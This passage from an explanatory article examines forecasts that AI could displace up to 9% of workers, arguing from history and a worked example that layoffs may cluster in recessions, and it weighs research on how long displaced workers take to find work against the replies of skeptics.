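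Briggs estimates that up to 9% of workers could eventually lose their jobs in the transition to AI, and that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Both figures assume that AI raises productivity by 15%. In August 2025 he and Dong estimated job losses of 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%, using the same assumption, so the higher estimate doesn't reflect a larger assumed productivity gain. In June 2026 Briggs said the 9% was about 15 million people over a decade, and that he expected them to move to new jobs.

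If 15 million people lost their jobs evenly over ten years, that would be 125,000 a month, or about 8% on top of current layoffs. That would be painful for the people affected, but the economy could probably absorb it. If half of them lost their jobs during a two-year recession, that would be more than 310,000 a month, on top of the recession's ordinary layoffs.

The argument for bad timing comes from earlier technology. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't climb back. He also found that employment in 25 occupations disrupted by past technology fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

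A simple example shows why companies might behave this way. An insurer has 100 claims clerks and buys software that can do the work of 20 of them. Eight clerks leave voluntarily each year.

- If business grows by 5% a year, the insurer needs 84 clerks after one year and 88 after two. Without hiring or dismissing anyone, it has 92 after one year and 84 after two. The surplus disappears by itself, and the insurer starts hiring again.
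- If business falls by 15% in the first year, the insurer needs 68 clerks and has 92, so it dismisses 24. Without the software it would have needed 85 and dismissed seven.

The software removes the same fifth of the jobs in good times and in a recession. In good times employers post fewer vacancies, and in a recession they dismiss 17 more workers. If Goldman is right, AI displacement before a downturn should look like the current labor market, with slow hiring and few layoffs.

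The history is suggestive, but it covers only four recessions, and a pandemic caused the one in 2020. Factories also lay off machine operators in recessions even when no new machine replaces them. The jobs' failure to return is better evidence of automation than the layoffs themselves, though companies moving production abroad would have produced the same pattern.

There is also some tension in Goldman's forecast. The bank expects the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 and doesn't forecast a recession, yet it expects AI displacement to pick up in the years after that. It must therefore think either that AI can start to displace more people without a downturn or that a downturn is likely later. In October 2025, its economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei were already predicting that growth with few new jobs would be normal for some years and that AI's full effects might stay hidden until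 a recession (Fortune, 2025).

### How long displaced workers take to find work

People who have lost jobs since 2025 in occupations exposed to AI took about a month longer to find new work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Mei published these estimates in October 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported them in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Mei found that the effects were similar in size to those of earlier technologies, which he had traced back to 1979.

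Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and younger ones about three weeks longer. This is consistent with the Stanford finding that employment has fallen most among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, because Mei studied people who had lost a job, while many of the young people missing from the payroll records were never hired.

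People who lost jobs to technology in earlier waves were worse off for years. Their earnings grew more slowly than those of other displaced workers, and they were more likely to become unemployed again. Younger, college-educated and urban workers among them lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as the others. Programmers who lose their jobs to AI might therefore do better than the machinists and typists of the past, although Goldman thinks it is too early to say whether education helps this time.

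These estimates cover people who lost jobs that AI could affect, a much larger group than people who lost jobs because of AI. The larger group includes, for example, an accountant whose employer went bankrupt. If accounting firms are hiring slowly for other reasons, she will take longer to find work, and AI will seem to be responsible. The one-year result also does not cover the people in this year's AI-cited cuts, because nobody dismissed in 2026 had been out of work for a year when Mei published.

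### What the skeptics reply

Skeptics think the layoffs may never come in the form Goldman expects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", one that changes work gradually. In Narayanan's account, AI does more of a job's core task, and people spend more of their time checking and supervising it. If that is right, a recession would not reveal a large hidden surplus of workers, because employees helped by AI would still be busy.

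The software company whose developers doubled their output doesn't fit this view well, because automated review took over much of the checking there. The need for people to check code may therefore shrink too.

The political writer Richard Hanania thinks managers keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output, such as having people to boss around, sharing the blame when something goes wrong, or avoiding guilt over dismissals. He also points out that world economic growth and interest rates look ordinary. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Hanania sees almost no movement toward that, and with unemployment at 4.0% he is right so far, although the five years run until 2030.

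Hanania's account of managers may actually help Goldman's case. A manager can keep people he doesn't need while profits are good, but they will be the hardest to defend when sales fall and the owners demand savings. Hanania's argument explains why layoffs have been low, but it doesn't show that they will stay low.

SIEPR, the Stanford research institute, offers a simpler explanation, that the whole labor market has softened and AI has had little to do with it. A low number of layoffs in a growing economy fits both explanations equally well, so another year like 2026 would not show which is right, but a recession might. If Goldman is right, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI should fall further than it did in past recessions of similar depth, and it should stay down after the economy recovers.
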